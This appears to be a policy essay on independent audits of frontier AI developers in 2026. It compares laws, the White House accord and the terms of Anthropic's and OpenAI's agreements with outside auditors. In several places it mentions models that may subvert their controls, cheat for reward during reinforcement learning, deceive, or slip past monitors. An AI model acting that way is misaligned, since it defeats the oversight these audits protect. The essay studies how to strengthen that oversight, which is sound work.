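Large customers can refuse to buy from unaudited developers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements for areas such as health and defence. A rule like this mainly rewards developers for being audited at all. When the US government required agencies to use evaluated computer systems, for example, most vendors aimed for the lower grades. To reward rigour, the buyer has to specify an assurance level, read the audit report's stated limits and refuse to waive the requirement when an unaudited product is newer or cheaper. A defence ministry can do this, but a small company buying access to a chatbot probably can't, and will just check whether the product is described as audited.

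An insurer can reward stricter audits with lower premiums. Suppose a fault gives a developer a 10% chance each year of a $500 million claim. If an unaudited developer has a 20% chance of having the fault, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. A clean report from the mild audit lowers the chance of a fault to about 15% and the expected cost to $7.5 million. A clean report from the strict audit lowers the chance to about 5% and the expected cost to $2.5 million. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $7.5 million for the strict audit but only $2.5 million for the mild one. The extra $5 million would cover most of the $6 million that the developer in the first example needed.

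A real discount would be smaller, because insurers have seen too few AI accidents to price them confidently. Developers may also see no need to buy separate AI cover if their ordinary business policy doesn't mention AI, because they can hope that it already covers an accident. Insurers then get no chance to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, whether the answer is yes or no. They also want governments that buy AI to require developers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

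If any audit shielded a developer from lawsuits, developers would look for the most lenient auditor. California chose more limited protection in SB 813, which its governor signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. A victim's lawyers could presumably argue that the audit was weak, so a rigorous one should protect the developer better. It is unclear how much better, and a developer's lawyers may still fear that a rigorous audit will produce evidence against their client.

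### Rivals, customers and public anger

Rivals and customers can easily see whether a developer has been audited, but not how well. Developers therefore tend to copy one another's announcements, as they did in September 2026 with pledges to give outsiders access similar to that of employees. Competition can also lead a developer to support a law requiring audits, because a developer that already works with outside auditors would give up less than its competitors if audits became compulsory. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, though not the whole bill.

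An incident can change minds faster than any of this. After the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic, the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The White House also changed its position. President Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". But in a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, and on 29 September Trump endorsed outside auditors, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

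Public anger creates pressure for a quick, visible response, and it can focus attention on the last failure at the expense of the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's language about models that hack other systems to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anger also fades. The Bangladesh Accord's organisers signed up clothing brands within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, and a drafter who has a full protocol ready before an incident can sign up developers just as quickly.

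### The rules in late 2026

Few developers have a legal duty to be audited yet, but several governments have written rules or asked for promises:

| Measure | Who has to be audited | What the auditor judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Developers of the most capable models that sign it, with exceptions | The model's risks | None in the Code itself, though the AI Act allows fines |
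| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, by promise | Whether internal controls work | None |
| Illinois act, with audits from 2028 | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the developer obeys the act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | No developer | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors can lose their registration |
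| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had over $50 million in revenue | Whether the developer follows its safety plan and, for the largest, whether its safety measures are adequate | Up to $1 million a day |

#### The EU Code

A developer can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code. A signatory is expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate one of the most capable models before releasing it. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

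Both exceptions let the developer make the first judgement, as Local Law 144 did. A developer could also make the second exception more likely to apply by offering poor terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and some may turn down such rushed work.

The EU's AI Office could narrow this exception. The European Commission describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A developer could hardly claim to have found no qualified evaluator if many scored well, but it could easily do so if the standard were so high that few qualified.

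The Code also has rules for testing after release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless equally safe models are available. Signatories can't retaliate against people who test in good faith, and must normally allow them to publish within 30 business days. These terms are more generous than those of most audit contracts, but they cover the models and not the company. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models in August 2026.

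#### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

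The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records an earlier promise of security testing before release, partly by independent experts. On paper, the 2026 accord goes further, since it also calls for outsiders to check the company's controls and gives directors a role. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. A company could therefore keep its promise by having a friendly firm do a light check.

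Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies' record on their 2023 promises suggests that moral pressure works unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without saying so publicly would have scored badly.

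#### Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year, an auditor will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which among other things requires developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk.

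The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists subjects that the plan must cover but doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. A developer could write an undemanding plan, follow it and pass, much as chemical companies could under Responsible Care. The act forbids payments that depend on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it still lets the developer choose its auditor.

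The penalties are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost. Bad publicity would probably be the stronger deterrent. The duty may still have some effect before 2028, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit first to find problems.

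#### California

California's two laws regulate auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI rules to register by 2029. An auditor can't check its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors that the state has vetted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' sponsors, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", but neither law requires developers to get an outside audit.

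The state may go further. Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend by mid-November whether vetted auditors should work inside leading developers. That September, California also made independent child-safety audits compulsory for companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). Legislators may find it easier to impose a duty when the victims are known and sympathetic than when the harm is a future catastrophe.

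#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* is pending in a House committee and has sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan. The bill would require two kinds of audit. Large developers would need a yearly check that they follow their own safety plan, as in Illinois. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their plan, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The second audit is much more demanding because a developer could not pass it just by following a weak plan.

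Several terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would reward rigour. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it against the unredacted text. The department could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeat checks that worked in Gujarat.

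A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, praises this arrangement because verifiers could compete and improve their methods while the government judged their results. The risk of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But serious accidents are rare, so a lenient verifier could do well for years before it was caught, and developers would still choose and pay their verifiers.

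The standard is vague. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this to justify a lot of risk, and few auditors are qualified to weigh the benefits against the risk.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might attract auditors who fear lawsuits, but it goes well beyond the conditional protection that Brundage and colleagues propose. A verifier that overlooked evidence as obvious as PIP's missing gel purchases would probably owe the victims nothing.

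### Starting mild and tightening later

The reasons to start with voluntary audits are largely practical. Auditors are still learning which checks find faults, and a law written too early could require the wrong ones for years. Voluntary audits also give developers time to learn that outsiders can keep their secrets. Developers moved from short tests to embedded evaluation without a law forcing them to. The White House accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

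Critics reply that early weak terms become the norm. The EU Code partly defines best practice by what developers already accept. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit repeats much of the Illinois act almost word for word, including the developer's right to restrict the auditor's note-taking. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations called for compulsory independent audits and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act creates this risk because it would ban states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among the ban's targets. As introduced, the bill is stricter than the Illinois act, but Congress could weaken its audits and keep the ban.

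There is some historical evidence for each side. Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside certification, which is a long time to wait for a voluntary programme to improve. But section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act started out strict and was later loosened, so a strict start isn't permanent either. Terms can also improve when they are copied. Illinois gives auditors access to "materials", while the FRONTIER Act adds staff and systems and requires timely access.

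Whether to accept a weak law now or hold out for a strong one depends on how likely the weak law is to be tightened. Suppose ten developers have two serious faults a year between them. Audits under a weak law passed now would detect 30% of those faults, or six over ten years. Audits under a strong law would detect 80%, but if the law took three years to pass, they would find about 11 in the remaining seven years. If the weak law would never improve, holding out is better if the strong law's chance of passing is above 54%. If the weak law has an even chance of becoming strong after three years, that chance must be above 85%. This assumes that there would be no law at all if the strong one failed, and it ignores the false assurance that a weak law creates, which would favour holding out.

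A drafter can reduce this risk by writing the tightening into the first agreement. The developer might accept a limited audit in the first year, a moderate-assurance audit of its monitoring in the second, and an auditor chosen by someone else in the third. Each step would take effect automatically unless both sides agreed to postpone it and published their reasons. The developer would start with an easier audit and have time to prepare for the stricter ones. It could still leave, but the agreement should require 90 days' public notice, so that customers, insurers and regulators can ask why it is leaving just before a stricter audit.

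## Judging the agreements signed in 2026

A reader can judge an audit agreement before the auditor has found anything, because the terms largely settle what the final report can show. Anthropic and OpenAI made several agreements with outside auditors in 2026, and enough of the terms are public to compare them. A useful yardstick is the open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

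1. Independence. The developer doesn't own or govern the auditor or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The auditor keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Several viewpoints. The developer brings in several audit organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
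3. Transparency. The auditor publishes its methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak freely to the developer's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. The auditor has reasonable protection against lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if its conclusions are unflattering.
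5. Access like that of senior staff. The auditor gets the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter isn't neutral, because some of the signatories work for Transluce, METR or SecureBio, which would all benefit if developers accepted it. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, though, and evidence from older regimes supports much of the list. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest under a system that stopped factories from choosing and paying them, and confidential inspections of American nuclear plants worked best when the findings reached people who could act on them.

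A missing condition weakens some audits more than others. Readers can judge how much by asking whether it could have hidden evidence against the report's main claim. For example, an auditor who can't read staff messages can still measure how often a monitor catches staged sabotage, but can't say much about whether managers ignored warnings.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check that the developer follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the finished models and how the developer trains them. Amodei compared this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals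 did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a month later, covers most of Amodei's promise. It gives METR wide access and lets it report on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. OpenAI's agreements with four auditors, announced on 16 November, are a first phase of limited projects. They mainly cover training, which three of the four auditors will examine. None provides for the incident analysis that METR had asked for, or for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

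OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro. The accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI has a good case that it is keeping that promise. But Mowshowitz points out that the company's announcement didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

### The terms side by side

The table includes an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

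| Agreement | Team and length | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Risks, incidents and practices, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Four claims about whether models subvert their controls, for agreed models and periods | Approved staff; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
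| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved researchers | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not part of the announced access | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
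| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | The monitoring system as it stood on 21 July | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the auditors couldn't independently disclose this |

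Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

### How close the access comes to an employee's

Anthropic has come closest to the letter's standard. According to Reuters, METR's team has roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The exclusion of customer data fits the letter's exceptions, but the other two exclusions go beyond them.

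If Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry into an incident, its findings might be privileged, and METR would then have to reconstruct what happened from logs and interviews. Without knowing a model's architecture, METR can't confirm for itself how much of the model's reasoning happens in text that a monitor can read. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic may share architecture case by case, which would help if METR can request it when a finding depends on it. Boero adds that the embedded team works apart from METR's other staff, so fewer colleagues can check its reasoning.

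So far, only METR has this access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. An auditor in the middle tier would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

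The OpenAI agreements offer less. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every protocol should copy this term, since it gives the developer a reason to grant requests without requiring it to reveal secrets.

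Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in late September, called for access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later Apollo agreed to much less, but it got the kind of evidence its argument required. According to UA.News, this includes relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question models saved partway through training. Apollo still lacks an employee's freedom to follow a lead into records or conversations that nobody agreed on beforehand.

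#### Who chooses the interviews

Letting a developer choose whom an auditor interviews can do more damage than it seems. METR held about fifteen interviews for its study of Anthropic's pace of research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Suppose an auditor also interviews 15 people, in a department of 60 where 3 know that a manager dismissed a serious warning. If the auditor picks the 15 at random, there is about a 59% chance of reaching at least one of the three. If the developer picks them and leaves those three out, the chance is zero, even if it left them out only because they were busy.

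OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if Apollo already knows whom to ask for. The auditor could make that right more useful by drawing some names at random from the staff list and publishing how many of them the developer refused.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale also objects that none of the four auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are often the best record of what people knew at the time, but they also contain personal remarks and unrelated trade secrets, so a developer has fair reasons not to hand over everything. A workable compromise would be to let the auditor search the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and monitoring.

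### What the auditors may publish

OpenAI's publication terms have improved in a year. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts for pre-release testing. Assessors needed written approval to publish anything. Confidential information included the assessor's own work, everything an unreleased model produced, and the terms of the contract, so readers might never learn what the assessor had agreed to.

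Apollo Research and Transluce both described the terms of their agreements when they announced their projects in 2026. Both can also say in their reports how those terms limited them. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to allow this disclosure an essential part of the pilot. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to discount the findings, and the earlier contracts could prevent them.

The agreements still differ in what they let developers redact. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions in reports by METR's embedded team. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded auditor learns. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule but hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding usually comes with confidential details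 that give OpenAI another reason to ask for the cut.

Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. This comes close to what the letter says about boards, although the committee is part of the Foundation, whose company Transluce is assessing.

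#### Models that only OpenAI uses

The most serious restriction on Transluce is that its staff can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for its own use, even though they will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception well in the released models but badly in the internal one, the public would read only the favourable result. Transluce can say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a drafter should make sure that this right also applies when results about a whole model are withheld. Even one sentence saying that the internal results would make the conclusion less favourable would prevent the worst misunderstanding.

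#### What employees tell the auditor

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week in May. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

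The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour is unfair to the company. But interviews are most useful for learning what the records don't show, which is also what Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm. Reports should therefore give the number of attestations that OpenAI refused and the general subject of each, such as "gaps in monitoring".

#### The summer pilot

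The pilot with METR and Redwood Research had the weakest terms for readers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times. The auditors couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI accepted better terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that same summer. It could redact any non-public information from that report too, but according to Redwood Research, the two sides worked out wording to describe the cuts. The report opened with a statement of whether the investigators believed that anything important had been left out without a description. Weaknesses in a monitoring system are more dangerous to describe than a past incident, so it was reasonable for the monitoring audit to have a shorter public report,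 but that doesn't explain why its auditors couldn't say how much OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before auditors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company issued in September. Such a delay fits the concern for security in the letter, provided that each agreement sets a date after which the auditor can publish anyway.

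### Independence, disagreement and retaliation

Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee for this work. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its study of the company's pace of research, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and supply devices and a workspace. OpenAI's general policy is to offer every outside assessor payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it. Readers of the Apollo and Goodfire reports should therefore check whether those two assessors accepted payment.

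Goodfire's work fits the first condition least well. It will use its own commercial platform to study OpenAI's models from the inside, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. Still, it has obvious reasons to keep OpenAI happy. Its work may make the models safer, but it is best treated as help for the developer, like a good consultant's work, and any reassurance it offers deserves less weight.

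METR's independence from Anthropic is also open to question. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties as close as some of these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Both points are correct, but they don't show that METR's work is worthless. Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

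#### Four auditors with four different questions

OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills, which seems to satisfy the second condition. But each is examining a different question, so they may have little to disagree about. If only Transluce examines the alignment tests, no other auditor's result can show that Transluce was too generous.

Apollo's and METR's investigations overlap the most. Apollo will ask whether training rewarded subversion, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI gave both of them records from that run, each could write down its conclusions before seeing the other's, and they could publish the differences. OpenAI would have to supply few extra records, and readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on the auditor.

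Mother Jones criticizes OpenAI for giving each auditor different terms. Different terms can be justified, since a study of a model's internals needs different access from a review of test results. But they make the four reports harder to compare, so each report should describe its terms in the same format. Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 standard for this.

#### What a harsh report could cost

METR and Transluce won't lose a fee over a harsh report, but they could lose their access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. So Transluce will probably be negotiating for better access while it writes a report that might embarrass OpenAI. The two sides could remove much of this pressure by signing the second agreement before Transluce delivers the first report.

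The letter has a gap here as well. It protects auditors from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

### The dismissed researchers and OpenAI's replies

Before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and he takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

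All three see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalls that during his last week at the company, he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. All three also argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

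The three critics know more about the negotiations than others do, but they also have a grievance against OpenAI. The auditors' own announcements support the critics' main factual point. Transluce says its access isn't employee-like, and Apollo says it can speak freely only to approved staff. The terms can't show whether OpenAI means to hide anything, but an agreement should protect readers even if the developer does mean to hide something.

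The dismissals could weaken the audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who isn't sure what counts as inappropriate sharing will probably tell an auditor less, and the auditor's report won't show what was left out. A developer can make staff less afraid to talk by giving them a written list of topics they may discuss and promising not to discipline anyone for answering honestly about them.

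Mother Jones adds that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the auditors investigate. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The criticism applies more strongly to Apollo and Transluce than to METR, which can set its own priorities within the training run it will study.

In one of OpenAI's three replies, Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the auditors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. The reply is fair in that few outsiders have ever been able to question partly trained models or read the records of a company's largest training run, but OpenAI decides which safety claims are key.

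Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. That is true of formal standards, but the letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had agreed to broader access the month before.

Raila also said that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is the most persuasive reply, because outsiders can check the plans behind it. Transluce's second assessment should cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't settled its scope. If neither assessment has started by the middle of 2027, the critics will have been right about where the agreements were heading as well as where they started.

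### What each report could support

An honest, competent report can still fail to support the conclusion readers want from it. The table gives an example of each kind for every agreement.

| Agreement | A conclusion the report could support | A conclusion it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic followed its own monitoring rules in a random sample of internal cases | Customers aren't misusing Claude, since METR can't see their data |
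| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The agreed records of certain models contain no sign of attempted subversion | No OpenAI model has tried to subvert its controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests miss a certain kind of deception in released models | The tests work on OpenAI's most capable internal model |
| METR at OpenAI | The largest run produced misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed | OpenAI's other training runs are free of it |
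| Goodfire at OpenAI | A study of a model's internals found the source of an unwanted behaviour | An independent body has confirmed that OpenAI's models are safe |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Two outsiders found weaknesses in the monitoring system within three weeks | The system is now sound |

An auditor needs less access to find a fault than to rule one out. METR needs only one example to show that OpenAI's monitors missed something, but no number of clean records from one run can rule out problems in the others. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of a serious alignment fault, the largest run accounts for 30% of that risk, and METR would detect 80% of the faults there. If a fault exists, METR then has a 24% chance of detecting it. By the earlier formula, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to only about 16%, even if METR does excellent work.

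Apollo may not be able to support even the narrow conclusion in the table. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo has already promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, and if the limits do prevent a definitive finding, that list may be the most informative part of its reports.

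### Reports published so far

By early December 2026, neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four auditors appears to have published a report under the new agreements. Transluce was only just due to start. Two other pieces of work have produced results that help show what such agreements can deliver.

Auditors in the METR and Redwood Research pilot found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system while they worked, so their findings describe an earlier version. A better agreement would have reserved a few days for the same two people to return and repeat their tests, so that readers wouldn't have to take OpenAI's word for the fixes.

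METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic came out on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that this work began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, whereas the embedded team faces only narrowly defined redactions.

The study is still the best available example of what outsiders can learn with deep access to a company. METR did the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. It held interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

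The result was useful but imprecise. METR's best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

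The study therefore supports the claim that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal. The public can't learn from it whether the speed-up will last, because Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow it down. METR's embedded team could return to that question under its stricter redaction rules. If Anthropic lets the team publish such an analysis, that will be good evidence that the new terms are better in practice as well as on paper.
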